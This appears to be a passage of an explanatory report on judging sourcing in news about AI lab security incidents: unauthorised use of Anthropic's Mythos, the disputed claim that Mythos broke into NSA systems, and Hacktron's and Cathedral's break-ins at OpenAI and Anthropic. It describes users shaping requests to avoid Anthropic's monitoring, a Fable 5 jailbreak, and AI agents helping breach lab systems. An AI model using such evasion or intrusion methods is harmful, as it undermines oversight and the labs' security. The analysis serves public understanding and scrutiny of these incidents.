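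The demonstration does not show that the group had the weights, because a model running on Anthropic's computers looks the same on screen as a stolen copy running elsewhere. To prove possession, the group would have had to run the model offline, or keep it running after Anthropic had cut off their access. The source apparently claimed neither. In *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating*, an article for the technology site The Verge, Hart (2026) distinguished the incident from "wholesale theft of the model". However, the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) was *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*.

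The demonstration also doesn't show how many people were involved. A reporter who watches one person at a keyboard can't tell how many others have the same access. "A handful" was the source's estimate, and the source may not have known if another member had let in a friend. The demonstration can't confirm when the access began either, because someone who has access in late April may have got it the day before. Dated screenshots would help if they were genuine.

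The group's purposes are even harder to establish. The person said its members wanted to play with new models, not to cause havoc. The person also said they had tried tasks such as building simple websites and had avoided requests related to hacking, so that Anthropic would not notice them. This may well be true, and admitting that they tried to avoid detection is unflattering. But someone who had used Mythos to attack a bank would also have reason to tell this story, and could choose screenshots that supported it.

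Like a company's admissions, the source's account is most credible where it could harm the person giving it. The source could have lost their work, and perhaps been prosecuted, for saying they had used a restricted model without permission, so that statement is more credible than their description of the group as small and harmless, which could only help them. The source also claimed that the group had access to many other unreleased Anthropic models. This claim could harm them too, but it would also impress a forum whose members hunt for information about such models, and the demonstration as described covered only Mythos.

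The demonstration also does not establish that the use was unauthorised. The source had permission to use Anthropic's models for evaluation work, but the public has not seen the contracts and account settings that determine whether that permission covered Mythos. Bloomberg described the use as unauthorised, and the source's fear of reprisal and efforts to avoid notice suggest that the group thought so too.

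Hart asked two outside experts about the case. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, called it an "entirely imaginable" kind of failure that the security industry had dealt with routinely for 20 years. Pia Hüsch of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, said the incident illustrated how many people might be able to do the same without great technical skill. Their comments make Bloomberg's account easier to believe, because the group would not have needed unusual abilities, but they do not independently confirm that the incident happened.

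Olejnik also pointed out that Anthropic can log and track the use of its models. If Anthropic kept the requests, it could settle much of what the demonstration left open, including when the use began, how often it happened and whether anyone had asked for help with hacking. Counting the users would be harder, since several people can share one login.

Hart concluded that Anthropic evidently had not been monitoring closely enough, because a reporter found the access before the company did. That seems fair for a model Anthropic had described as very dangerous, especially one that was supposed to have few users. But people using a contractor's access to build simple websites may have looked much like a contractor at work.

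### Anthropic's reply

Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) came out on the same day as Bloomberg's story and included Anthropic's statement that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through a supplier's environment. According to SiliconANGLE, the company added that there was no indication that the activity had extended beyond the supplier or affected Anthropic's systems.

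This is a negative finding from the beginning of an investigation, and the search may have been brief. It also doesn't answer the question the demonstration raised, because the group could have used Mythos every day for two weeks without affecting Anthropic's other systems. Anthropic's statement gives some reassurance about source code, customer data and weights, but it doesn't establish what the group had asked the model to do.

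If Anthropic has since published the result of its investigation, it is not easy to find. Anthropic's security post of 31 August covers the later break-ins by its own models. As of early December 2026, the only public evidence for the group's size, purposes and access to other models appears to be one person's account.

### A claim with nothing to look at

The value of the demonstration is clearer in comparison with a second story about Mythos, for which the outlet described no such evidence. In *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, published by the news site Semafor on 13 June 2026, Albergotti (2026) reported that the White House had restricted access to the model partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used it. Albergotti cited a single "person familiar with the matter" and mentioned no documents. He acknowledged that it was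 unclear which organisation had accessed the model, how it had done so and how the White House had found out.

This is a claim about what officials suspected, so the source could be right even if no Chinese group had ever accessed Mythos. Someone who had attended the relevant meetings would know of the suspicion directly, which would satisfy a newsroom's rules, but might know of any access only secondhand.

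People willing to be named gave different accounts. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the government had received a warning that Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, could be jailbroken, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the restrictions. Neither statement disproves the suspicion, since officials may have had reasons to keep it private. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) treated the different explanations as parts of one decision, which is also possible.

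In yet another version, nobody broke in. The CyberSec Guru's *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim* relays reports, traced to the Washington Post and Wired, that officials were alarmed about SK Telecom, a South Korean company with suspected ties to China. SK Telecom had received access to Mythos 5 through Anthropic's programme for selected organisations. The CyberSec Guru is a blog that summarises second-hand accounts of news reporting, so this version needs caution. If it is correct, however, the access that worried the White House was authorised, and there was no security incident. Bloomberg's story was less open to this kind of confusion because its source could show the model in use.

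### Whether anonymous sources are worth the risk

The best argument for using anonymous sources is that some incidents would otherwise stay hidden. OpenAI had decided not to disclose the forum intrusion, and employees would have risked their jobs by speaking about it openly. AP accepts anonymity for whistleblowers in that position, and *Who said that?* (Ashford-Grooms, 2025) gives a similar justification for its use at the American broadcaster NPR. In the Mythos case, a person admitting to unauthorised use would have been very unlikely to volunteer their name.

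If reporters covering AI labs could use only named sources, they would also depend far more on company spokespeople, whose statements the company has approved, and on former employees who have already fallen out with it. News Literacy Project's *Evaluating unnamed sources in news reports* quotes a Times national security editor on the difficulty of reporting on government: "It's almost impossible to get people who know anything to talk". Reporters covering AI labs may face much the same difficulty.

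Readers can't test an unnamed person's motive or knowledge, and newsroom rules don't remove that problem. The New York Times already had a policy of using anonymous sources only as a last resort when it relied on one to report, wrongly, that an attacker in the San Bernardino shooting had posted openly about jihad on social media. iMediaEthics' *New Anonymous Source Policy at New York Times to help protect ‘Integrity’* reports that Margaret Sullivan, the paper's public editor at the time, thought it had often failed to follow its own policy. The NYU course describes a CNN story that relied on a single anonymous source to link Trump administration officials to a Russian investment fund, and says two editors and a reporter had to resign over it.

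In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey cited by the Ethics and Journalism Initiative, 68 per cent of Americans said that an anonymous source has at least some influence on whether they find a story credible, including 21 per cent who said it has a great deal. But "anonymous source" can mean a contractor who shows a reporter the model in use or someone passing on an official's suspicion. The contractor's demonstration is stronger evidence, so a reader who discounts both equally will misjudge at least one of them.

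Mistakes may also go uncorrected for longer in reporting on AI labs than in other news. Other witnesses and official records tend to contradict a false claim about a public event. But often only the lab and its suppliers have the records that could correct a false claim about the lab's internal systems, and readers have good reason to be wary of a company's denial. A lab that wants people to believe its correction therefore has to publish more than a denial, such as the dates of the activity, the number of accounts involved and how it searched for them.

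## How claims change when other outlets repeat them

Most people learn of a break-in from an article that shortens someone else's reporting. These articles are often written in a hurry, and changing a few words can change the claim. In June 2026 a US senator made a remark about Anthropic's Mythos at a committee hearing. Ten days later, people on social media were saying that the model had hacked the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects the US government's classified networks. Nearly every step in between is public, so readers can see who changed what.

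### From a Senate hearing to a "hack" of the NSA

The story began when General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, privately told Senator Mark Warner something about Mythos before the hearing. Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, so it is believable that Rudd briefed him, but Rudd's own words are not public.

On 11 June Warner told the Senate Banking Committee that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. His account was secondhand, and he named Rudd as the source. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of powerful models before their release, so he had a reason to choose a striking example. His widely quoted sentence does not mention a test, so it left out any explanation Rudd had given of the circumstances.

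On 14 June The Economist quoted Warner accurately in an article about the US government's order barring foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. The article did not explain how Mythos had come to be inside classified systems. Few people noticed the quote for about a week.

According to Yellow's *Mythos NSA Hack Claim Goes Viral*, an AI commentator and a prediction-market account spread the quotation over the weekend of 20 and 21 June. Virtual Uncle's blog post *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America* reports that some social media posts began "BREAKING: NSA confirms". These posts attributed the senator's claim to the NSA, which had confirmed nothing, and many readers took the event for a real attack.

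Shashank Joshi, The Economist's defence editor, who wrote the article, responded on X on 21 June: "It would be a mistake to read that literally, I think." He admitted that he should have added caveats, and supposed that the result "surely" depended on other tools and very particular conditions. That was a sensible inference, but he did not attribute it to a source.

On 23 June an unnamed US official gave a different account in the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together, and the model had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours. This did not mean it could exploit them in that time, the official added. The official thus mentioned the test, which had been missing, and said "identified vulnerabilities"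 instead of "broke into", without repeating "almost all". The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

A US official also told Joshi that Warner had misunderstood Rudd, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The official said the work was red-teaming, in which authorised testers attack an organisation's systems to find weaknesses.

An authorised test is much more believable than a hack, because Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported in April, from two sources, that the NSA was already using Mythos Preview. If the agencies did run the test themselves, there was no security incident. The official's account still leaves open how far the model got, including whether it exploited the flaws later and how many systems had them. Officials also have a reason to play down an embarrassing result, just as Warner had a reason to play it up.

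### Changes that recur

Writers who repeat a report can make a test look like an attack by leaving out who was using the model and with whose permission. They can also turn a vulnerability into a break-in by treating finding a way in as getting in. The headline of Euronews' *Anthropic AI cracked classified US systems within hours, officials say* (2026), which ran on 24 June, the day after the official's account appeared, made this second mistake and turned one official into several. The page's address has the milder "found flaws", which suggests that an editor strengthened the headline. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, rewrote the same story that day without either of the headline's mistakes and attributed it to a single unnamed official.

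A claim of access becomes a claim of theft when a writer refers to the data in a system instead of the system itself. Warner had spoken only of systems, but on the evening of 21 June, Moscow time, the Russian news site Lenta.ru published *Нейросеть взломала засекреченные данные Агентства национальной безопасности США* (2026) ("Neural network hacked classified data of the US National Security Agency").

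When a writer leaves out a supplier's name, often because readers have heard only of the lab, the report makes the supplier's system appear to be the lab's own. The headline "OpenAI hacked" would be wrong for the theft from Mixpanel, as would describing the April use of Mythos Preview as a break-in at Anthropic. CyberWire (2026) reported that Anthropic had no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

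Qualifying words also disappear. IBTimes UK used "reportedly" in the headline of *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* and noted in the text that no government agency had confirmed the claim. Defence Industry Europe, in the full headline of *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models*, stated as fact that Mythos 5 had penetrated NSA systems during tests. Mishra (2026), in a short summary titled *Mythos broke into all US NSA classified systems in hours*, kept "almost" in the text but dropped it from the headline. "Reportedly" is a weak warning because readers still don't know who made the report, but an outlet that leaves it out is vouching for the claim.

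Repeated reports can also make sources sound more authoritative. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* called Warner "another witness" who had testified, as if he were a new source who had seen the event. Even The CyberSec Guru, in a post devoted to tracing the claim, described Rudd as "testifying" about his own agency. Neither man is among the four witnesses listed on the hearing's official page, the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026).

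Some writers treated events that happened close together as cause and effect. The government imposed its restrictions on 12 June, the day after Warner spoke. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* gave 11 June as the date of the test and suggested that the result explained the restrictions. But 11 June was the date of the hearing, which began at ten in the morning. If the test took place that day, the NSA would have had to run it, and Rudd to hear of it and tell Warner, before Warner spoke. The article also presented Anthropic's comments about a jailbreak of Fable 5 as the company's reply to the NSA claim, but according to The CyberSec Guru, Anthropic's statement had not mentioned the NSA's systems.

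Names and versions are also easy to confuse. Headlines about research by Hacktron, a security company, named different versions of Claude. VPNCentral's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Reportedly Broke Into NSA Classified Systems During Test* identified the model in the NSA story as Mythos 5, but Warner had said only "this tool", and the NSA had been using Mythos Preview since at least April.

A detail can also enter a story without a source and later turn out to be right. Henderson's summary page, *NSA chief reportedly says Anthropic's Mythos AI breached classified systems in hours*, already described a red-team exercise by 21 June, two days before the official's account appeared. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* stated this as fact on 22 June, and Straight Arrow then cited IBTimes UK for it. VPNCentral credited The Economist, but The CyberSec Guru noted that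 The Economist's account did not mention the exercise. Somebody may have had a good source or made a good guess from the April report. On 22 June, a careful reader could have called the exercise likely but not confirmed.

### Many articles, one source

The number of articles making a claim is a poor guide to how well supported it is. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a claim has a 1 per cent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 99, and that a report of it is four times as likely to appear if it is true as if it is false. One report then multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 99, a chance of just under 4 per cent.

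If ten reporters independently find the same thing, each report multiplies the odds that the claim is true by four. Together they raise the odds about a millionfold (4^10 = 1,048,576), which makes the claim almost certain. Ten rewrites of one report raise the odds only fourfold in total, because the other writers would copy the first report whether or not it was true.

Rewriters who do some checking of their own fall in between. In the table, nine of them each ask a different person one question, and each answer multiplies the odds by 1.2.

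| What a reader has found | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| One report, with or without nine plain rewrites | 4 | 3.9% |
| Two independent reports | 16 | 14% |
| One report and nine rewrites with a little checking | about 21 | 17% |
| Ten independent reports | about 1,050,000 | 99.99% |

A second independent report supports a claim better than any number of copies of the first. After Lenta.ru published its story on 21 June, RT (2026), Life.ru (2026), AiF (2026) and RIA Novosti (2026) all repeated the claim within seven hours and credited The Economist. The only evidence in all five stories was one sentence from one senator.

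Copies are harder to spot when they appear under different names. After the New York Times reported that the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5, RT wrote its own version. The Baton Rouge Post, a site named like a local newspaper, republished RT's version as *US spy agency loses access to key AI tool*. The California Telegraph, the Iran Herald, the New Zealand Star, the Philippine Times and the Russia Herald carried the same text with the same timestamp. All six credited RT, but someone scanning search results could easily take them for newspapers on several continents confirming the same fact.

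By the end of June, the claim about the NSA's systems had at most three known sources: Warner, the official who spoke to the Associated Press and the official who spoke to Joshi. Both officials were anonymous, so they may be the same person. The sources also disagree. All of them support the claim that Mythos did something notable to classified systems, but only Warner supports the claim that it broke into almost all of them.

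### Tracing a story to its first source

A reader can often do this in a few minutes:

1. Choose the most specific part of the claim, such as a quotation, a number or a date, and search for it. Headlines are a poor starting point because editors rewrite them.
2. Open the source that the article credits, then the source that one credits, until an article relies on a named person, a document or its own reporting. If an article credits nobody, look for earlier articles with the same details.
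3. Find the original statement itself. The Senate Banking Committee webcast its hearing, so anyone with access to the recording can check Warner's words and what he said before and after them.
4. Ask how the speaker knew. Warner had heard it from Rudd, and the public trail stops there.
5. Compare the wording at each step and note where each new detail first appears. Treat a detail with no source as unconfirmed, even if it sounds reasonable.
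6. Look for later statements by the same people, including corrections on social media that never reached the original article.

Software that rewrites articles makes this harder because it replaces ordinary phrases, so a search for an exact sentence may find nothing. Quotations, names and unusual numbers are more likely to survive. Shared mistakes also help reveal copying. In the RT article, the apostrophe in "Anthropic's" was missing on all six sites, and six editors are unlikely to have made that mistake independently.

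Automated summaries may also blend several reports. ByoViral's *N.S.A. Lost Access to Powerful A.I. Model Amid Anthropic Dispute*, which reads as though a program assembled it, credits five news organisations at once for a general statement about the dispute, so a reader can't tell which of them reported what. Citizen Portal's *Chair frames AI as economic opportunity and national security risk* (2026), a summary of the 11 June hearing, is more useful because it discloses that AI wrote it and may have made mistakes, and it directs readers to the video.

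Invented technical detail is especially dangerous because it makes a story look better informed. BestHub's *NSA Director Claims Anthropic’s Mythos Cracked Nearly All Classified Systems in Hours* described Mythos moving between systems inside the network, a detail that neither Warner nor the officials had mentioned. Conflicting details are a weaker warning sign. The CyberSec Guru became suspicious because some sites credited Mythos with finding a 17-year-old flaw in one operating system, and others with a 27-year-old flaw in another. The sites may have garbled one discovery, but Mythos may equally have found both flaws.

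### What later reports can add

A later article deserves more weight than the first if its writer has found new information. The Associated Press found an official who could describe the test. Defense One spoke to two people familiar with the NSA's use of Mythos, and one said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions, so articles announcing that the NSA had lost "Mythos" may have overstated the loss. New documents would help even more. The CyberSec Guru reported that, as of 21 June, no incident report or technical bulletin about the test had been published. A detailed one could resolve the difference between Warner's account and the officials'.

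New interviews can help readers understand how a claim spread. Sofia Rubinson of NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, told Straight Arrow that corrections often fail to reach the people who believed the original claim. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Hacked the NSA’s Most Sensitive Systems ‘in Hours’* (2026) still appeared three days after Joshi's correction.

When an outlet publishes a correction as a separate article, readers can still find the uncorrected original. IBTimes UK published its "Cracked" story on 21 June and a debunking of it the next day, and a search could lead a reader to either. Old stories can also mislead after the facts change. Many of the June articles described the restrictions on Anthropic's models as in force, but the Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos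 sends mixed signals* (2026) reported.

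## Researchers who break in and publish what they found

The first source for a story is sometimes a post by the people who broke in. In *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob describe getting into the ChatGPT accounts of OpenAI employees in July 2026, and from there into the company's code. The three also give their real names, and they work for Hacktron, which sells security products and services. In October, the Washington Post reported that Cathedral, a security startup, had got into internal systems at Anthropic.

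These accounts are firsthand, and the lab can check them against its logs, so it could quickly expose a researcher who invented a break-in. But the researchers often have something to sell. The rules for bug hunters also expect them to stop once they have shown that they got in, so their reports don't prove how much further they could have gone.

### Bug bounties and coordinated disclosure

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find security flaws and report them privately. OpenAI launched one in April 2023 through Bugcrowd, a company that runs such programmes for others. Fortune (2023) reported that by the next day Bugcrowd listed 14 flaws and an average payment of $1,287.50, though most payments were between $200 and $300. OpenAI raised the maximum to $100,000 in March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025). Pogorelec (2026),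 in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported a further increase in November 2026. Typical payments are far smaller. DIGIT gave an average of $590.95 over three months, when OpenAI had rewarded 417 bugs in total.

Researchers who want a bug bounty have to follow the company's rules. BestHub's *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty* summarises OpenAI's original rules. Researchers may test only the systems on a list and may use only their own accounts unless OpenAI gives permission. If they come across confidential data, they must stop, report it and delete any copies. BestHub added an unsupported detail to the story about Mythos and the NSA, so its summary needs checking against OpenAI's current policy, which is linked in the contact file OpenAI publishes for researchers. Researchers who follow such rules usually get "safe harbour", a promise that the company will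 not take legal action against them.

BestHub also describes a rule that researchers must keep the details secret until OpenAI clears them for publication, typically within 90 days of the report. This is a form of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes only after the maker has fixed it, so that criminals don't learn about a flaw that still works. Because the lab has usually seen the claims before they appear, an outright falsehood is less likely to be published. But the lab can also ask the researchers to leave things out, and OpenAI had Hacktron remove a link from its post.

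Companies want proof with each report because so many reports are worthless. A language model can write a plausible report of a nonexistent flaw faster than an engineer can rule it out. In July 2026 GitHub, which stores code for other companies, split its bug bounty program into public and private schemes after a flood of AI-generated submissions (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

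### What a harmless trace proves

Proof of access is a harmless trace or sample that researchers use to show they got in. They might leave a file with an agreed name on the company's server, or copy a single record that only an insider could see.

A trace left inside the company's systems gives the company better evidence than a copied record does. The company can check its own logs to see which account created the trace and when, and the researchers don't have to look at anything sensitive. But the public can't see the trace and has to rely on the company to confirm that it exists. Outsiders can examine a copied record, though they can't always tell whose system it came from, and copying it may have exposed someone's private information.

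Either kind of proof establishes only that the researchers had access to one part of a system. If they stopped there, they may have been close to something much more valuable, or further access may have been blocked. When they write that an attacker "could have" reached email or source code, they are making a prediction. It may be well informed, but the company can't confirm it from its logs because nobody took that step.

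Published break-ins are also a biased sample, because researchers rarely publish failed attempts. Suppose 50 teams try to break into a lab, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 per cent. The public would then read about a success but not about the teams that failed. A published break-in therefore doesn't show that any competent team could have done it, though the lab loses its secrets even if only one team gets in.

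### Hacktron and OpenAI

Researchers at Hacktron gained control of OpenAI's community forum early on 25 July 2026. The forum runs on software from another company, Discourse, and let people sign in with their OpenAI accounts. A flaw in that sign-in system meant the researchers could get from the forum into employees' ChatGPT accounts. Some employees had connected those accounts to other services, including the one that held OpenAI's code.

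To prove they had access, the researchers opened a pull request, a proposal to change code, in OpenAI's main internal repository. They write that they chose this method to avoid learning anything sensitive. The post gives the request's number, 1186742. The public can't check it, but anyone at OpenAI with access to the repository could look it up and see which account opened the request.

The pull request is strong evidence that the researchers controlled an account with access to the repository. It doesn't show that they could have put their change into a product, since companies normally require a colleague to approve changes first. It also doesn't show how much code they read. Readers have to rely on Hacktron's statement that it held back, but OpenAI can check its records of what the account opened.

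The post also makes claims that the pull request does not prove. Its subtitle refers to "repositories", but the pull request was in one. The introduction says the researchers compromised several employees' accounts, but the request came from one. Both statements may well be true, and OpenAI could check them. The post also says the researchers could "potentially" have reached many other connected services, including Slack (a workplace messaging service) and email. In the terms used for other incidents, that is a claim of exposure, while the pull request is evidence of access.

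The dates in the post are consistent with each other. The researchers began looking at the forum's software on 23 July and stopped all testing at about 15:30 UTC on 25 July. That is at most about 64 hours, which fits their claim to have reached the code in less than 72. OpenAI confirmed a fix at 22:49 that evening, roughly 14 hours after the researchers' first report.

Hacktron's researchers had reported the problem before they entered any employee's account. According to their timeline, they filed the report between 08:00 and 10:00 and opened the pull request between 13:30 and 15:30. The first reply from OpenAI in the timeline is at 22:49. Hacktron's reason for continuing was to demonstrate the practical impact of a flaw that might otherwise have looked minor because it was in a help forum. But under the original rules, as BestHub summarises them, researchers needed explicit permission to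 use anyone else's account, and OpenAI could have tested that step itself.

On 28 July, Discourse issued a public security advisory about the flaw in its software, providing a check that depends on neither Hacktron nor OpenAI. *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did* (Trent, 2026) notes that Discourse rated the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10. The advisory confirms that the way into the forum was real, but it can't confirm what happened inside OpenAI.

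The advisory also helps settle a disagreement about dates. Hacktron's post and Trent both put the events in late July, but Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, put them a month earlier, in June. A reader who had only Deutscher's article might conclude that Discourse had left its other customers exposed for a month, when it published its fix within three days of Hacktron's report.

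### Whether the repository held model weights

Deutscher relayed a claim from the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources that the repository contained "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". If so, those secrets were probably the most valuable material within reach. Hacktron's method of proof was meant to avoid reading them, but an intruder with other aims would have had no reason to avoid it.

The repository probably did not hold the weights of OpenAI's leading models, though the evidence is indirect. Code repositories are designed for text. GitHub by default blocks any file over 100 megabytes, so a one-terabyte model would have to be split into at least 10,000 pieces, and companies have much better places to keep files of that size. The Journal's sources were evidently willing to stress how serious the breach was, and they spoke of algorithms. Hacktron had a strong commercial reason to mention weights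 if it had reached them, but it claims only code and accounts.

None of this amounts to an inspection of the repository, and it leaves open whether someone could have used the repository to get to the weights. Code that loads a model has to refer to where the model is stored, and programmers sometimes leave working keys in code by mistake. Hacktron stopped before testing whether the repository offered such access. The evidence supports the inference that the repository held no weights, but showing that the weights were never at risk would require evidence from the systems that store them.

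### What the $6,500 payment means

On 1 September OpenAI marked the report as resolved and paid $6,500. That is about 11 times the average that DIGIT gave, but 6.5 per cent of the maximum OpenAI had announced in 2025. The sum looks small for a route into the company's code, and a reader might infer that OpenAI thought little of the finding.

OpenAI gave a different explanation in a comment that rootxharsh and colleagues reproduce. It said its programme explicitly excluded the forum hosted by Discourse, so the payment was for "the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse". The payment is good evidence that OpenAI accepted the sign-in flaw as real and as its own, but poor evidence of how much harm the whole chain could have done, because the payment covered only part of it.

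The exclusion is defensible because a lab can let outsiders attack its own systems but can't easily give permission for attacks on another company's. But criminals have no such limits, so researchers who must stay away from suppliers can test only part of what an attacker would try. The Anthropic case also depended on a supplier's software.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

*AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) was among the first articles to relay the Washington Post's story, on 26 October. The Post had reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report. Cathedral's AI agents had entered Anthropic's systems through other companies' business software, which Anthropic used for sales and administration. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gave a much fuller account in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) ("Cathedral, an AI startup founded by former DOGE members,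 says it breached Anthropic's internal systems within 12 hours"). DOGE was the US government's cost-cutting office. The Chinese account has passed through a newspaper and a translation, so its substance is more dependable than its exact wording.

| Point | Who vouches for it | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers reached limited parts of the sales, HR and IT systems | Both sides | Agreed, though logs could show how much "limited" covers |
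| They had access to Slack discussions of advanced models | Cathedral | Slack's access records |
| They did not reach customers' conversations, AI code or weights | Anthropic | Logs of the systems that hold them |
| They first failed for days against Anthropic's own software | Anthropic | Both sides' records |
| They broke some of the bounty programme's rules | Anthropic | The written rules and the logs |
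| They did not disclose everything they did | Anthropic | Cathedral's report set beside the logs |
| The findings matter for national security | Cathedral; Anthropic calls this exaggerated | No log; this is a judgement |

Cathedral and Anthropic both accept that outsiders got into those systems. That much is well established, because Cathedral benefits if the breach looks serious and Anthropic benefits if it looks trivial. Anthropic added that the systems held business contact details for some customers and partners, along with basic records of user accounts. This is more believable because Anthropic had no need to volunteer it.

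Anthropic's denial about weights and code is an unqualified statement about its own systems, and it calls for the same caution as other such denials. Nothing Cathedral reportedly lists contradicts it. The draft mentions meeting notes, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages in which staff discussed advanced AI models.

Those Slack messages may be the most valuable item on the list. Anthropic's denial, as 凤凰网 relays it, covers customers' prompts, the models' replies, the code and the weights, but not employees' conversations about research. As with the OpenAI staff forum that a hacker got into in 2023, readers can't tell how much the discussions revealed.

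The Post asked an outside expert, Alex Stamos, to assess the draft. Stamos used to direct the Stanford Internet Observatory and is now chief information security officer at Cognition, which makes AI coding tools and so competes with part of Anthropic's business. He thought the researchers had found significant problems. He considered connecting outside applications to company systems risky for everyone, but thought Anthropic had fallen short in managing its suppliers.

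Stamos had read the draft, so his assessment supports Cathedral on whether the flaws mattered. But he couldn't tell from the draft what had been left out of it, so his assessment doesn't help with Anthropic's accusation that Cathedral had failed to disclose all its activity. Cathedral's reported defence was that it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, in line with good practice. That doesn't answer the accusation either, because a researcher can take very little data and still give an incomplete account of what they did.

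Anthropic's accusation is specific enough that a third party with Cathedral's report and Anthropic's logs could test it in a day or two. Until someone does, it is an unverified claim by a company that had just been embarrassed. It is still worth taking seriously, because Cathedral has its own records and could publish them if the accusation were false.

On national security, Cathedral argued that weaknesses in ordinary office software could endanger the infrastructure of the most advanced organisations, and that American companies should treat its findings as a warning. The first claim is reasonable as a general worry. To apply it to Anthropic's models, Cathedral would have to show a path from the sales and HR systems to the code or the weights, and it appears to have shown none. Anthropic did report the breach to federal officials, so it did not regard it as trivial, but companies often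 make such reports as a precaution.

### Twelve hours and several days

Cathedral's best-known claim is that its agents needed less than 12 hours. An Anthropic spokesperson said that Cathedral had first spent several days attacking the company's own software without success. Both accounts can be true if the two companies counted from different starting points.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Cathedral's agents attacked Anthropic's own software for eight hours a day on four days without getting in, then turned to the business tools and got in after 11 hours. The whole effort took 43 hours of running time over five or six days. Cathedral can truthfully report a break-in that took under 12 hours, and Anthropic days of failure before it. The accounts conflict only if Cathedral meant that less than 12 hours had passed since its first attempt on any Anthropic system.

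Readers can't tell much about the effort involved from "12 hours" unless Cathedral also says how many agents it ran. Ten agents working in parallel for 12 hours do 120 hours of work.

Which figure is more useful depends on what a reader wants to know. The failed days matter for judging Anthropic's defences as a whole, because they suggest that the company's own software held up against one determined team. But 12 hours is the better estimate for an attacker who already suspected the business tools were vulnerable and could have skipped those days. The headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, gives only the shorter figure, and that of Tangermann (2026), *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, omits the exact number.

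Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. If so, its defences worked better than the headlines suggest, though "some" implies that the monitoring missed the rest, and an alert helps only if someone understands it in time. Anthropic has found no sign that anyone other than Cathedral used the same flaws.

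### What the researchers stood to gain

The publicity was probably worth much more to Hacktron than the $6,500, which wouldn't support three people for long. In its post, Hacktron invites companies that may have the same flaw to get in touch, and it ties the OpenAI break-in to a wider research project with its own name and website. Cathedral sells AI security tools to the US government and to companies, so a story about AI agents breaking into a famous lab is close to a product demonstration.

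OpenAI soon partnered with both firms. On 2 November, a week after the first reports about Anthropic, it announced that Cathedral's researchers would help test its defences. OpenAI's post quoted Cathedral's chief executive, Gavin Kliger, praising OpenAI for setting an important example. On 6 November OpenAI announced a partnership with Hacktron, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). Hacktron advertises the partnership in a banner above *How an OpenAI Model Hacked Hugging Face*, by Pedhapati, one of the three researchers.

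OpenAI's partnership with Hacktron makes Hacktron's July account more credible, because OpenAI had the logs and would be unlikely to partner with a firm whose claims the logs contradicted. Its partnership with Cathedral is much weaker support for Cathedral's account of Anthropic, because OpenAI competes with Anthropic and had no access to its logs.

Such agreements can also let researchers test what a public bounty excludes. OpenAI asked Hacktron to test its connections to other companies' services, which its public bounty had partly excluded. With permission, researchers can do more than leave a harmless trace and can check whether a break-in would give them access to other systems. The public may learn less from this work, however, because a lab that pays for a private test usually has a say in what the testers publish.

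A commercial interest is most likely to distort the parts of a report that the lab can't check. OpenAI's logs can confirm a pull request, but they can't show how much of the work an AI model did on Hacktron's computers. Hacktron says it used Anthropic's Claude models to help find and exploit the forum flaw, and headlines emphasized this. Trent objected that this account was incomplete, because people had chosen the target and the sign-in flaw was OpenAI's own mistake. Anthropic's records of Hacktron's sessions with Claude could show who did what. Cathedral sells AI security tools, so the share of the work that its agents did by themselves is a selling point. Its claim about that share therefore needs more support than its other claims, but has the least.

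### An open database at DeepSeek

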